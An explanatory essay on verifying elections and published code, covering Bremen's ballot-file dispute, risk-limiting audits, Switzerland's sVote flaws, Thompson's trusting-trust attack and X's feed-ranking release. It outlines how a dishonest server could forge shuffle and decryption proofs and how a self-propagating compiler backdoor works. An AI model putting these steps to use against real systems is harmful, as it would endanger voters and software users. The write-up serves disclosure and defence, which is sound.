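The judges also had a reason for withholding the district numbers. They feared that releasing them could inhibit people from voting freely, because others might guess how they had voted, though they did not find that release would directly violate the secrecy of the vote. Voters can distribute their five votes in so many ways that a particular combination can serve as a signature. Someone could announce how they will vote, or be told how to, and others could look for that combination in the file. The smaller the area, the easier it is to link a ballot to a person.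 *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues, 2017) explains that election researchers call the deliberate use of such signatures the "Italian attack", after a practice once common in Sicily.

This reason is less convincing than it looks, because even a ballot with only 100 names and lists allows about 92 million ways to distribute five votes. An unusual combination agreed in advance would probably be unique in the whole state, so a vote buyer would not need the district number to find the ballot. Withholding the number protects people better against curious neighbours, who may know which party somebody supports but not the exact combination of votes.

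### What the voter objected to

By the time the case reached the constitutional court, the voter accepted that he had been able to watch the teams enter the ballots properly. He complained that nobody could see what happened to the data afterwards. Most of the missing votes had disappeared at that stage.

He found the official explanation of the errors plausible but could not verify it without district numbers. He argued that with these numbers, people could compare the file with the official result district by district and check samples from the file against the paper ballots, which would make manipulation much harder.

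The judges replied that the returning officer had by then agreed to release the ballot numbers, so that people could check whether the paper ballots matched the file. But they also pointed out that only certain election bodies may re-examine ballots, and that a court may order a recount only to remedy an error already established. Citizens have no right to inspect the ballots to prepare a complaint. The voter could therefore compare the result with the file, but had no way to check whether the file matched the paper ballots.

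The voter's check had a gap because the file came from the same program as the totals. If the program had recorded some votes for one party as votes for another in both the file and the totals, the voter's sums would still have matched. Bremen relies on the observers at the tables, the printed lists and the five ballots from each district to catch such an error.

The complainant in the 2020 case had similarly argued that samples logically cannot show whether a sum is correct. The Staatsgerichtshof Bremen answered that observers could follow the running totals and that officials could recalculate the result in a spreadsheet. Both sides were partly right, because a complete check needs a sample to test whether people and software entered the ballots correctly and a second calculation to test the addition.

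The 2023 complainant's demand for open source code is weaker, because without a hash comparison nobody could have checked that the computers in the counting halls were running the published code. The Wahlprüfungsgericht Bremen agreed that an open-source program could make elections more public, but found no legal requirement for one.

### Checking the result instead of the program

The Bremen case depended on software independence, the property that an undetected software error cannot cause an undetectable error in the result. Rivest and Wack (2006) proposed it as a standard for American voting systems. Rivest is the cryptographer who devised ThreeBallot, and Wack worked at the US standards institute NIST.

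Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, proposes testing a system by supposing that an attacker can secretly replace any of its software. If the attacker could then change the outcome without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. The Nedap machines fail this test because every record of a vote passed through the program. Bremen's count passes because, even if an attacker controlled every computer in the halls, counting the paper ballots by hand would give a result different from the altered one.

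Rivest calls a system "strongly" software-independent if officials can correct a wrong outcome without holding the election again. With well-kept paper ballots, they can do this by counting by hand. Some cryptographic systems also qualify, but voters have to do more to use them.

*A Declaration of Software Independence* (Jamroga, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) cites considerable evidence that voters rarely check what a machine has printed for them and seldom notice altered votes. In Bremen the voters mark the ballots themselves, so the recount does not depend on them checking a machine's printout.

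Rivest sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system". It works only where there is something separate to count again, which most answers from an AI model lack. Rivest thought it reasonable to ban voting systems that depend on their software. If authorities wanted to certify one anyway, he would expect publication of the source code, a formal proof that the program is correct and proof that the machine is running that program.

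However, a paper record that nobody looks at gives no assurance. Jamroga and colleagues therefore define software independence relative to the checks that are available. A system may be software independent if somebody can use a certain check, but not if that check is too expensive or the law does not provide for it. They also distinguish a system that people can verify from an election that somebody has verified.

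Bremen clearly has the first, but it may not do enough to achieve the second. Another objector to the 2023 elections told the Wahlprüfungsgericht Bremen that the state's rules, unlike the federal rules and those of most other states, do not provide for a control count.

### How many paper ballots are enough?

Recounting every ballot would settle the matter, but in Bremen it would take days. A risk-limiting audit often needs far fewer ballots. Bernhard and colleagues define it as an audit that must never change a correct outcome and must correct a wrong one with at least a certain probability, for example 95 percent. The risk limit, written α, is the largest allowed chance that a wrong outcome goes uncorrected, in this example 5 percent. Officials keep drawing ballots at random until the evidence is strong enough or they have counted all of them by hand.

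In a comparison audit, officials first add up the electronic records and check that they produce the announced outcome. Then they draw ballots at random and compare the paper with the electronic records. Stark (2023), in *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit*, notes that the efficient version, which compares single ballots, has so far required a record of every ballot and a link to the matching paper. Bremen's numbered ballots provide both. The voter had done the first step on his own, but he could not do the second without access to the paper ballots.

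Suppose 100,000 people vote in a race between two candidates, and the computer reports 52,500 votes for A and 47,500 for B. A leads by 5,000 votes, or 5 percent of all ballots. This percentage is called the diluted margin, μ.

If A did not really win, errors must have created the whole lead of 5,000 votes. One wrong record can add at most two votes to the lead, by turning a vote for B into a vote for A. So at least 2,500 records, or 2.5 percent, must be wrong. A ballot drawn at random would then match its record with a probability of at most 0.975. If each ballot is put back before the next draw, the probability that n ballots in a row all match is at most 0.975 to the power of n. For 119 ballots, this is below 5 percent.

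Stark (2010), in *Super-Simple Simultaneous Single-Ballot Risk-Limiting Audits*, turned this kind of reasoning into a practical method. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes that closely follows that paper, adds a factor γ = 1.03905. It makes the audit slightly longer, but a single ballot with the worst possible error then no longer forces a full hand count. If every ballot matches, officials may stop as soon as

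(1 − μ/2γ)ⁿ ≤ α

With μ = 0.05 and α = 0.05, this takes 124 ballots. For small margins, a simpler formula gives almost the same answer:

n ≈ 2γ · ln(1/α) / μ = 2 × 1.03905 × ln(20) / 0.05 ≈ 124.5

Rounded up, that is 125 ballots out of 100,000.

Errors in the sample make the audit longer. If one ballot recorded for A turns out to be blank, officials must check 150 ballots in total under the rule in the notes. If it is instead a vote for B, they must check 258. If such errors appear often enough to explain A's lead, the audit ends in a full hand count.

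The total number of ballots does not appear in the formula, so 125 ballots would also be enough for ten million voters. The margin matters much more, and with a lead of 1 percent, officials would need about 620 ballots. Without a record of each ballot, they would have to estimate the outcome from the paper alone, and the sample would grow roughly with the square of 1/μ, as Bernhard and colleagues explain.

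Bremen's officials already check more ballots than this. They check five from each district, and in 2023 they entered ballots late in over 100 districts, so the total must be more than 500. But these checks are not a risk-limiting audit. In 2019 the officials who had counted the ballots chose the five at their own discretion, according to the returning officer's evidence in the Staatsgerichtshof Bremen case, although the judges described the choice as random. Neither judgment mentions a rule for enlarging the sample when a ballot does not match. The officials also compared the paper ballots with the recording program, so they could not catch votes lost between that program and the official result.

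The formula would need adapting before Bremen could use it. Each ballot has five votes, so one wrong record can shift the lead between two parties by ten votes instead of two. The audit would also have to test the distribution of seats. Bernhard and colleagues say that methods exist for some proportional systems.

A risk-limiting audit checks who won, not whether the totals are exact, so it could have confirmed the Bremen outcome with 354 votes missing. The voter's addition was the stricter test in this respect. The audit also assumes that the paper ballots are correct. If somebody has removed or replaced ballots, comparing the rest with the computer's records may not reveal it, so officials first have to check seals, storage records and the number of ballots.

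Citizens can take part in much of this. They can roll the dice that determine the random sample and compare a ballot with a line on a printed list. But they need some probability theory to understand why 125 ballots are enough, and that fits less easily with the German requirement that people be able to check an election without special knowledge. A full hand count avoids that difficulty but takes much more work.

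## Switzerland: e-voting code published before use

Officials in Bremen can recount votes because people mark them on paper. Swiss citizens who vote over the internet leave no paper ballots to recount, so Switzerland requires the voting system to produce mathematical evidence that the count is right. It also requires the cantons, the Swiss states, to publish the system's source code before they use it. In early 2019 outsiders read the code of a new system and found that an insider could change votes and still produce evidence that passed the official checks.

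Swiss e-voting trials began in 2004, according to the Federal Chancellery, which sets the technical rules. Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, offered the cantons the sVote system, made by the Spanish company Scytl. Four cantons had used version 1.0 since 2016, and it was certified for up to half of their voters, according to *How not to prove your election outcome*, a 2020 paper by Haines, Lewis and colleagues that brings together the findings on sVote. In 2018 Swiss Post proposed version 2.1 for the whole electorate, and the rules at the time required it to disclose the source code and allow a public review. Swiss Post and Scytl disclosed the code in early 2019 and invited hackers to attack the system in a public intrusion test.

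Access to the code came with a confidentiality agreement that required signatories to wait 45 days after their last exchange with the owners about a flaw before publishing it. But copies soon circulated online, and the researchers who found the most serious flaws used those copies.

### What the system had to prove

Before each vote, every voter receives a sheet by post with a secret code for each answer. The voter answers on their own computer, and the system sends back the code for the answer it received. If a virus has changed "yes" to "no", the code on the screen does not match the one printed beside "yes". This property is called individual verifiability. Comparing the codes takes no special knowledge, but the voter has to trust the printing office, which knows all the codes, and the cryptography that is supposed to stop a virus from obtaining the code for "yes" after submitting "no".

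The count is harder to check because the votes arrive encrypted, and servers must shuffle them before decryption so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) explains the ElGamal encryption method with small numbers. In its example, all calculations keep only the remainder after division by 23. The public key is 8, and a vote for candidate 2 might become the pair (10, 12). Encrypting the same vote with a different random number would give a different pair.

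A server can disguise this pair further without decrypting it. It picks its own random number, say 2, and multiplies the first number by 5² and the second by 8², where 5 is another public number. The result is (20, 9), which still decrypts to a vote for candidate 2. But a dishonest server could output (20, 22) instead, which decrypts to one for candidate 3. In the real system the numbers have more than 600 digits, and nobody without the private key could tell an honest pair from a dishonest one.

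In sVote 2.1, four servers processed the encrypted votes one after the other. Each put the votes in a new order, disguised them and removed one layer of the encryption. Each then had to prove that it had passed on the same votes it received and had decrypted its layer correctly. Revealing the new order would have exposed how people voted, so the servers used zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Auditors checked these proofs with a computer program.

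### The trapdoor in the shuffle proof

To prove a shuffle, a server first has to commit itself to certain numbers, much as if it put them in a sealed envelope. To commit to a number a, it picks a random number r and publishes

C = Hʳ · Gᵃ

where H and G are large public numbers. Later it opens the envelope by revealing a and r. It cannot claim to have committed to a different number, provided that it does not know how G and H are related.

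Suppose the server does have the exponent that relates G to H, and that G = H³. Then C is H raised to the power r + 3a. If the server committed to a = 5 with r = 10, it published H²⁵. It can later present a = 7 and r = 4 instead, because 4 + 3 × 7 is also 25. Cryptographers call such secret knowledge a trapdoor.

sVote's code created numbers like G by choosing a random exponent and raising a public number to that power. The exponent was the trapdoor. The security of the proof therefore depended on the program erasing the exponent, and no auditor could check that it had. The shuffle proof itself, which the cryptographers Stephanie Bayer and Jens Groth had designed, was sound, but only if nobody knew the trapdoor.

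*Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019), published on 12 March, described the flaw and demonstrated it. In the demonstration, a manipulated shuffle took in four votes, represented by the numbers 2, 2, 3 and 7, and put out 2, 3, 3 and 7. The proof passed verification even though one vote had changed.

An outside hacker could not have done this without first taking over one of the servers. The danger came from an administrator or a software supplier. To replace particular votes, the first server also needed the random numbers that the voters' computers had used for encryption, which it could get through a virus or a weak random number generator. Haines and colleagues describe another version in which the last server needed nothing from the voters. For that version, somebody had to rig the election's mathematical settings beforehand, and it worked only for some candidates.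 In either case, no extra check of the proofs could have revealed the fraud.

The researchers saw no sign that anyone had planted the trapdoor. They thought well-meaning programmers who did not fully understand the method could have introduced it by mistake, but noted that a deliberate backdoor would ideally look like an accident too.

### The weakness in the decryption proof

Two weeks later, *How not to prove your election outcome* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed that a server could also fake the proof of correct decryption. The joint paper reused this report's title.

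In the original form of such a proof, one side states its claim, the other replies with a random challenge, and the first must answer it, which is hard if the claim is false. To avoid this exchange, sVote let the server compute the challenge itself as a hash of its claim. This standard method is safe if the whole claim goes into the hash, because the server must then fix the claim before it can compute the challenge. sVote left part of the encrypted vote out of the hash, so a server could complete the proof first and then work out an encrypted vote to fit it.

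The server could not control the content of the altered vote, which would almost certainly be nonsense, and officials would treat it as invalid. An attacker who knew the random numbers used to encrypt certain votes could have cancelled votes for a candidate they disliked, but could not have transferred them to another candidate.

This attack would have left traces, because ordinary invalid votes were not supposed to reach that stage. But the audit instructions only required auditors to confirm that such votes were invalid, and the check then counted as passed. Haines and colleagues expected that investigators would struggle to find the cause without revealing how some people had voted.

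The voters' side of the system contained the same mistake. A virus could send a nonsense vote and still obtain the code for the answer the voter wanted. The codes would match when the voter compared them, but the vote would not count.

### Who had missed the flaws

The Federal Chancellery concluded that earlier evaluations and certifications had missed significant flaws that were found only through disclosure and independent study. Scytl also had a formal proof of security. Haines and colleagues found no reason to think the proof contained an error, but it assumed that the shuffle was sound.

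According to Scytl, the code already contained a proper routine for generating numbers like G. The system did not use it, and as far as Haines and colleagues know, none of the official auditors had noticed this.

Yet Swissinfo's *Hackers uncover ‘significant’ flaw in Swiss Post e-voting* reports that Swiss Post acknowledged that the error was identified in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Certifiers had overlooked the flaw, and even after it was found, nobody outside could see that the repair was incomplete.

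The trapdoor affected only version 2.1, which no canton had used in a real vote, but one of the other weaknesses also affected version 1.0. Swissinfo reported that Swiss Post and the Chancellery withdrew the system from the nationwide votes of 19 May 2019. The Chancellery said it had no indication that anyone had manipulated earlier votes. No version was used in the federal elections that October either.

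At the time of these findings, the Australian state of New South Wales was holding an election with other Scytl software, whose code was not open to public review. That software contained one of the same flaws.

### The rules since 2022

New rules that took effect on 1 July 2022 allowed cantons to apply for e-voting trials again, according to the Federal Chancellery's *E-voting* (2022). The rules also changed who examines a system and on what terms.

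| | In 2019 | Since July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that must let people verify both the recording and the count | Those open to the whole electorate | All |
| Who orders the examinations | Mostly the cantons, directly or through the operator | Mostly the Federal Chancellery |
| Getting the code | Under a confidentiality agreement | Free, online and without registration |
| Publishing a flaw | After a 45-day wait | The owner may ask for a wait, but cannot sue over a breach unless the person used the code commercially or in live operation |

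The Federal Chancellery's ordinance (2022) requires cantons to ensure that the public gets not only the source code but also the settings, the documentation, a list of known flaws and instructions that let experts run the system on their own computers. Cantons must also publish evidence that the installed programs come from the published code. Reproducible builds are one way to provide this evidence, and Bremen had nothing comparable. Widely used components from other suppliers, such as operating systems and databases, are exempt if their makers update them regularly.

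Cantons must publish the code "in good time", which the Federal Chancellery takes to mean about six months before use. The same ordinance's provision on public involvement requires cantons to answer reports of flaws, publish the answers and pay for useful findings about security (Federal Chancellery, 2022).

The man who runs the website Reversemode leads the ranking in Swiss Post's reward programme. His *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026) recalls a critical flaw he published in 2022, which let an attacker use a malicious USB stick to run any program on a machine in the voting system. He says the attack no longer works.

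The rules do not require every step to be checkable by ordinary citizens. Voters compare their own codes, but auditors may check the shuffle and the decryption for them. The Chancellery acknowledges that the auditors' evidence is sound only for someone who trusts that the auditors' own computer and at least one of the four control components are working properly. Letting citizens watch an auditor's laptop display a successful result would be unlikely to satisfy the German Court.

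### The system in 2026

In July 2026 Swiss Post invited outsiders to attack a copy of its e-voting system for almost three weeks. Dauner (2026), writing for the company in *Hacker test passed*, says that visitors from 5,479 internet addresses took part and submitted 85 reports. Swiss Post confirmed six flaws and paid about 38,000 francs. The most serious flaw could have made the voting server unavailable, but would not have affected votes already cast.

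The figures are better evidence about the servers than about the cryptography. None of the 26 reports in the test a year earlier concerned the cryptographic protocol or the source code, according to Swiss Post's *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test*. The code may have become very good, or few participants may have been able to judge it. In 2019 the decisive work was reading the code, which takes longer than a few weeks of attacks on a website. The Chancellery also commissioned examiners to look at the system. They include Orange Cyberdefense, whose *Security Audit Report* (2026) the Chancellery published in April.

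Five cantons offered online voting on 29 November 2026, and most plan to extend it, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) ("Cantons expand e-voting tests"). In St. Gallen, 16,740 people voted online. Neuchâtel took part for the first time since 2019. Inside IT's *Genf will E-Voting-Versuche wieder aufnehmen* (2026) ("Geneva wants to resume e-voting trials") reports that Geneva, which ran its own system until 2019, wants to start using Swiss Post's in June 2027.

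A sixth canton, Basel-Stadt, has suspended its trials after it could not decrypt the online votes in the ballot of 8 March 2026. The official result, Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Eidgenössische Abstimmung vom 8. März 2026* (2026), notes that 2,048 electronic votes were unreadable and did not count. About 10,300 Swiss citizens living abroad could have voted online, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026).

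The canton had stored a key needed for decryption on three USB sticks, and none of them worked. Swiss Post's servers and the encrypted votes were intact. Reversemode used the published code and specification to work out what was probably on the sticks. The votes had arrived normally, so the missing item had to be something that officials create before the vote and need only at the end. The electoral board's passwords fit best. The program uses them to compute the board's part of the key and then deletes them. They have at least 24 characters, which is too many to guess.

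Reversemode doubts that three sticks could fail together by accident and suspects that somebody deliberately entered wrong PINs until the sticks erased themselves. This is a guess, since a manufacturing fault or a mistake in preparing the sticks could also have affected all three. Prosecutors are still investigating.

The Basel government accepted that it had violated the political rights of one voter who complained. Because she had already won the finding she had asked for, Switzerland's highest court then dismissed her further complaint as inadmissible, and the votes stayed uncounted.

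Publishing the code did not prevent this failure, because the code was not at fault, but it did allow an outsider to explain the failure in some detail within weeks. Officials can still count paper ballots if a scanner is damaged, but nobody could open Basel's 2,048 electronic votes, even though they were intact.

### The case for publishing before use

The disclosure rules of the time covered only systems that let people verify both the recording and the counting of votes, so they did not apply to sVote version 1.0. Cantons used that version in real votes for about three years with a weakness that nobody had reported publicly. The code for version 2.1 had to be published, and researchers found its flaws before anyone voted with it. This comparison covers only two versions, and the newer one attracted far more attention. But the other safeguards had already been applied, and the flaw was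 still there two years after it was first discovered.

Scytl, the vendor, did not choose the people who found the flaw. A paid examiner works within a contract and often accepts the client's starting assumptions. Scytl's security proof assumed a sound shuffle, and the outsiders tested that assumption. They could also publish their findings, so somebody would notice if Swiss Post and Scytl left the repair half finished again.

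Haines and colleagues also argue that if the law does not protect people who study a voting system openly, the only people with a reason to look for flaws are those who want to exploit them. Switzerland's publication of the code benefited voters in New South Wales too, whose own authorities had not published it.

Publishing the code can be politically damaging because the public hears most about failures in the most open system. The 2019 findings damaged confidence in Swiss e-voting. Haines and colleagues reply that the findings should have damaged confidence in unexamined systems even more. That seems right, though voters who read only the headlines may conclude that unexamined systems are safer.

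### What readers of the code can miss

The trapdoor came from two short lines of code. Any programmer could have followed them, but only someone who knew what the shuffle proof assumed would have seen the problem. Haines and colleagues, themselves specialists, described the sVote code as convoluted, said they had inspected only a small part of it, and expected that further flaws might remain after the repairs.

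This supports the German Court's view that publishing source code is not enough to let citizens check the system for themselves. The Swiss Chancellery makes the more modest claim that publication reduces dependence on particular persons and organisations. Most voters have to rely on experts either way, but published code lets them rely on experts who have no contract with the vendor and can contradict one another in public.

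Even a perfect reading of the source code can miss an attack, because computers run the compiled program, which can differ from the source. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described such an attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. It has three steps.

1. Change the compiler so that it adds a hidden password whenever it compiles the program that logs users in. The login program's source code stays clean, but somebody who reads the compiler's source code will find the change.

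2. Change the compiler again, so that whenever it compiles a new copy of itself, it inserts both changes.

3. Compile this version once and install it. Then remove both changes from the source code.

All the source code is now clean, including the compiler's. But anyone who uses the installed compiler to build a new one gets another compromised compiler, which again adds the password to the login program. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself".

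David A. Wheeler proposed a test for such compilers in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). Testers compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then use the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been corrupted and the builds are reproducible, the final file is identical to the one the suspect compiler makes from its own source code. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in compatible ways to escape this test.

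The Swiss design offers another defence against corrupted server programs. If the proofs are sound, such a program can still process votes incorrectly, but it cannot then produce a proof that passes. Auditors can check the proofs with a program that somebody else wrote and compiled, so they need to trust the mathematics and their own tools, but not every server. In 2019 people found flaws in the mathematics by reading the specification and the code.

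### Does disclosure help attackers?

Vendors often object that attackers can read published code too. An attacker who finds a flaw first may keep it secret and exploit it on election day.

Keeping sVote's source code secret would have offered little protection. The people best placed to use the trapdoor were administrators and suppliers, who would have had the code anyway, so secrecy would mainly have shut out the researchers. Secrecy is also hard to maintain. Copies of sVote's code spread despite the confidentiality agreement, and the Dutch group had reverse-engineered the Nedap machine without its source code.

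If a canton publishes code six months before a vote, the vendor can fix the flaws people report while there are no votes to steal. An attacker who has found a flaw has to hope that nobody else finds it before the vote.

The objection is stronger for software already in use, because attackers can learn what to try from every public report of a flaw. The New South Wales flaw became public while people there were voting. For this reason, the Swiss rules let owners ask researchers to delay publication, and Haines and colleagues coordinated their announcements with the Chancellery and Swiss Post.

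### Code that AI models read

Publishing source code does not ensure that someone will read the right part carefully enough to find a flaw. In April 2014 the developers of OpenSSL, an encryption library that many websites used to protect passwords and payments, released an emergency repair for Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read parts of a server's memory over the internet. Researchers at Google and at the Finnish security company Codenomicon had found it independently. The flaw had been in the released code since March 2012, even though OpenSSL's source code had been public since 1998 and both defenders and criminals had strong reasons to study it.

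AI models were already doing some of this reading in 2024. That November, Google's Big Sleep team reported in *From Naptime to Big Sleep* that a language model with programming tools had found an exploitable memory error in SQLite, a widely used open-source database. SQLite's developers fixed the error the day they learned of it, before it reached an official release.

AI models strengthen the arguments both for and against disclosure. They make it easier to examine a large codebase, so a small canton or a volunteer group could now attempt a review that once took a team of specialists. They also help attackers, which makes it riskier to use software before anyone has reviewed it thoroughly. For a new voting system, both points favour publishing the code early enough to make repairs before the vote.

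It is less clear how much AI models help an ordinary voter. A person with no training can give the Swiss code to a model and ask whether it contains a trapdoor, but they cannot judge whether the answer is right. They would be trusting the model instead of a cryptographer.

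## What X and Apertus published, and what outsiders could check

In August 2026 the social network X, formerly Twitter, published more of the code behind its "For You" feed. According to Social Media Today, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, suggested that users who could not read the code could give it to any language model along with their own account data and ask what affected the visibility of their posts.

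X ranks posts with its own AI model. A language model may well explain X's published code correctly, but neither a person nor a machine can learn from the code which posts the ranking model will place higher, because that depends on its weights. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model, published the weights and training data as well as the code, so outsiders can check much more about it.

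### How X ranks posts

X's "For You" feed mixes posts from accounts a user follows with posts from other accounts. X (2026) describes the procedure in the README, the explanatory page of its public code repository.

A program called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Phoenix, the AI part of the system, supplies posts from other accounts. It turns what it has recorded about the user into a list of numbers, and every post into another list of the same length. For each post, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. With two entries per list, a user at (0.8, 0.1) and a post at (0.9, 0.2) give 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while a post at (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.17. Phoenix retrieves the posts with the highest totals. Training sets the entries, so no engineer decides what they stand for.

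Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted. A second part of Phoenix scores the remaining posts. It is a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, to predict the user's actions instead of the next word. It uses the user's past likes, replies and shares to compute the probability of each of 15 actions on a candidate post, from liking it to reporting it. The transformer cannot compare candidates with each other, so a post's score does not depend on which other posts are in the same batch.

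Ordinary code then combines the predictions:

score = c₁ · P(like) + c₂ · P(reply) + c₃ · P(repost) + …

Actions that X wants to encourage have positive multipliers, and actions such as blocking the author have negative ones. X also calls these multipliers "weights", but "constants" is clearer because engineers choose them, whereas training sets the weights inside Phoenix. Finally, the code lowers the scores of posts by strangers and of repeated posts by the same author, then sorts the list.

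In the README, X claims to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That is true of how Phoenix estimates relevance, but engineers still choose and tune constants in the code. Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter for engineers, found these constants in a sum over 22 actions in the May version.

### One formula, two rankings

Suppose Phoenix predicts that a user will like post A with a probability of 0.10 and reply to it with a probability of 0.02. For post B, both probabilities are 0.05.

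| | P(like) | P(reply) | Score if both constants are 1 | Score if the reply constant is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

Post A comes first if the constants are equal, but post B comes first if a reply counts more than 5/3 times as much as a like. Someone who knows the formula and all four probabilities, but not the constants, therefore cannot tell which post the user will see first.

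Outsiders were worse off than that after the January release, because they had neither the constants nor the model that computes the probabilities.

### What X left out in January and May

X had published feed code once before, in 2023, soon after Musk bought the company, and that release included some of the constants. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered as much as 75 retweets. The model's weights, the data and some key parameters were missing. Knight Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* mentions one early change to the file of constants, so the trade journalist Hutchinson (2026) is slightly too harsh when he recalls, in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, that X never updated the code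 despite Musk's promises.

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the new feed code, including the code that selects advertisements, within seven days and then again every four weeks. X published it on 20 January. The next update listed in the README came on 15 May, sixteen weeks later, and a much larger one followed on 13 August.

| Release | What X added | What outsiders still lacked |
|---|---|---|
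| 20 January | Code for gathering, filtering and scoring posts | The constants, Phoenix's trained weights, the training data, the advertising code |
| 15 May | A pipeline that people can run, a small trained demonstration model, code for placing advertisements in the feed | The constants, the weights of the Phoenix model in use, its training data |
| 13 August | The constants, rules that limit a post's visibility, training code, artificial data for experiments | The weights of the Phoenix model in use, its real training data, the advertising auction, some thresholds |

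PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reviewed the January repository and noted that X described the code only as "representative" of the model it used internally. Outsiders therefore could not assume that the published version matched the one X was running, even where the code was complete.

Independent researchers criticized the release. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) quotes John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who called the code "redacted". He objected that the release gave people the impression they could use it for an audit, which he considered impossible. X had withheld the constants "for security reasons", although it had published such numbers in 2023. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social networks to test other ways of ranking posts, could not reproduce X's feed because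 the model was missing from the release. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University most wanted the training data, because a model trained on biased data may be biased however carefully engineers write the rest.

Lazzaroni also told Engadget that the old system had counted actual likes and replies, while the new one uses predictions. But the Knight Institute's analysis shows that the 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities, at least for negative reactions. The clearer change is in how much the prediction depends on features that engineers had designed and outsiders could read about.

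In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg (Leibniz-HBI) argues that the earlier code openly showed a preference for Musk's posts, whereas any such bias is now built into the trained model. Phoenix has learned which posts attract likes and replies, and in Wiedemann's view populist and far-right accounts get a disproportionate share of both through anger and insults. The model could then favor these accounts without X writing a political preference into the code.

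This account of how such a bias could arise is plausible and consistent with the formula, which counts an angry reply as much as a friendly one. But researchers could not confirm or refute it from the January release. They would need to run the real Phoenix model on many users' histories and compare how it scores posts from different political camps.

The demonstration model that X added in May did not change this. It has two layers and comes with its accompanying files in an archive of about three gigabytes. People can use it to run the whole procedure and confirm that the code works. But if they fed it posts A and B, they would get its predictions, not those of the model that fills real feeds.

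### What people could check in August

The August release revealed the values of the constants. Antipov (2026) lists them in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), written for a Russian security news site. The constant is 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying the post's link, −31.2 for blocking the author and −234 for reporting the post.

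A reply therefore counts ten times as much as a like, as in the second version of the example. Post A now scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.02 = 0.15, and post B scores 0.275. Anyone who can multiply and add can check this step without knowing anything about computers.

The other published rules can also reverse the order. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walkthrough of the August code, describes a bonus for original posts when the poster and the user follow each other. If the bonus applies, the reply constant rises from 5 to 20, and post A would score 0.45 and overtake B. Reports matter even more. If Phoenix predicts even a one in 1,800 chance that this user will report B, B loses 0.13 points and falls behind A's original 0.15.

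Such tiny probabilities come from Phoenix, whose weights X did not publish. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repository, lists the weights among the omissions, along with the advertising auction and the prompts for the system that classifies posts. It also reports that X hid several severity thresholds by setting them all to 9.99. Outsiders can now recalculate the last step of the ranking, but only by making up the numbers that go into it.

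The published constants, 234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, multiply the probability that a particular user will report or like the post, not the number of reports and likes it already has. A report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a large constant to have any effect. Many readers misunderstood even this published part. They divided 234 by 0.5 and told each other that one report cancels 468 likes. X added an explanation to the code the next day, Antipov reports.

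Public code let people correct this mistake quickly but did not prevent it. Readers of the code also disagree on simple matters, such as how old a post may be. Antipov gives a limit of 48 hours, while *A Like Is Worth 0.5* finds different limits in different parts of the system and describes a single figure as too broad.

The Knight Institute's analysis of the 2023 release had warned that people could use published constants to game the ranking. The warning has some merit, because anyone who knows that copied links count 20 has a reason to ask followers to copy links. But gaming is less of a concern here than with a formula that counted clicks, because a manipulator has to change what Phoenix predicts about other users. X evidently decided the risk was acceptable, seven months after citing security as the reason for secrecy.

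People outside the company also need to know whether X runs the code it publishes. In July Musk promised to make the entire codebase open source, "with no exceptions", after a security review. He also promised to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the app used the same code. IT之家's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026) ("Musk pushes for X to go fully open source") reported on 25 July that X had not named any auditors or explained how an audit would work. In the August release, some settings depend on which experimental group a user is in, so reviewers would have to confirm each group's settings as well as the code.

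Pensler mentions in *Auf GitHub* ("On GitHub"), a report for the German site ComputerBase, that unnamed scientists saw the code before its release. A voter or user would need to know who these scientists were and what they looked at before relying on them.

X also began testing Under the Hood, a tool that gives selected users a file with statistics on labels that may have limited their visibility. The file covers labels that X attached to their account and posts over the past month. Users need an account at least a year old and at least ten posts in that month. Like Bremen's ballot file, X's file lets people look at a result without understanding the program. But a Bremen voter could compare the ballot file with an official result that had come through a second program, whereas an X user has only the company's own list and would not notice if a label were missing.

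### What the Apertus developers released

EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, developed Apertus with the national supercomputing centre CSCS. The paper *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) introduced two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The team trained them on 15 trillion tokens of text in more than 1,800 languages, with about 40 percent of the text not in English. A later version, Apertus 1.5, appeared in 2026.

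Along with the weights, the team released the training code, the data preparation scripts, versions of the models saved during training, and the tests they had used.

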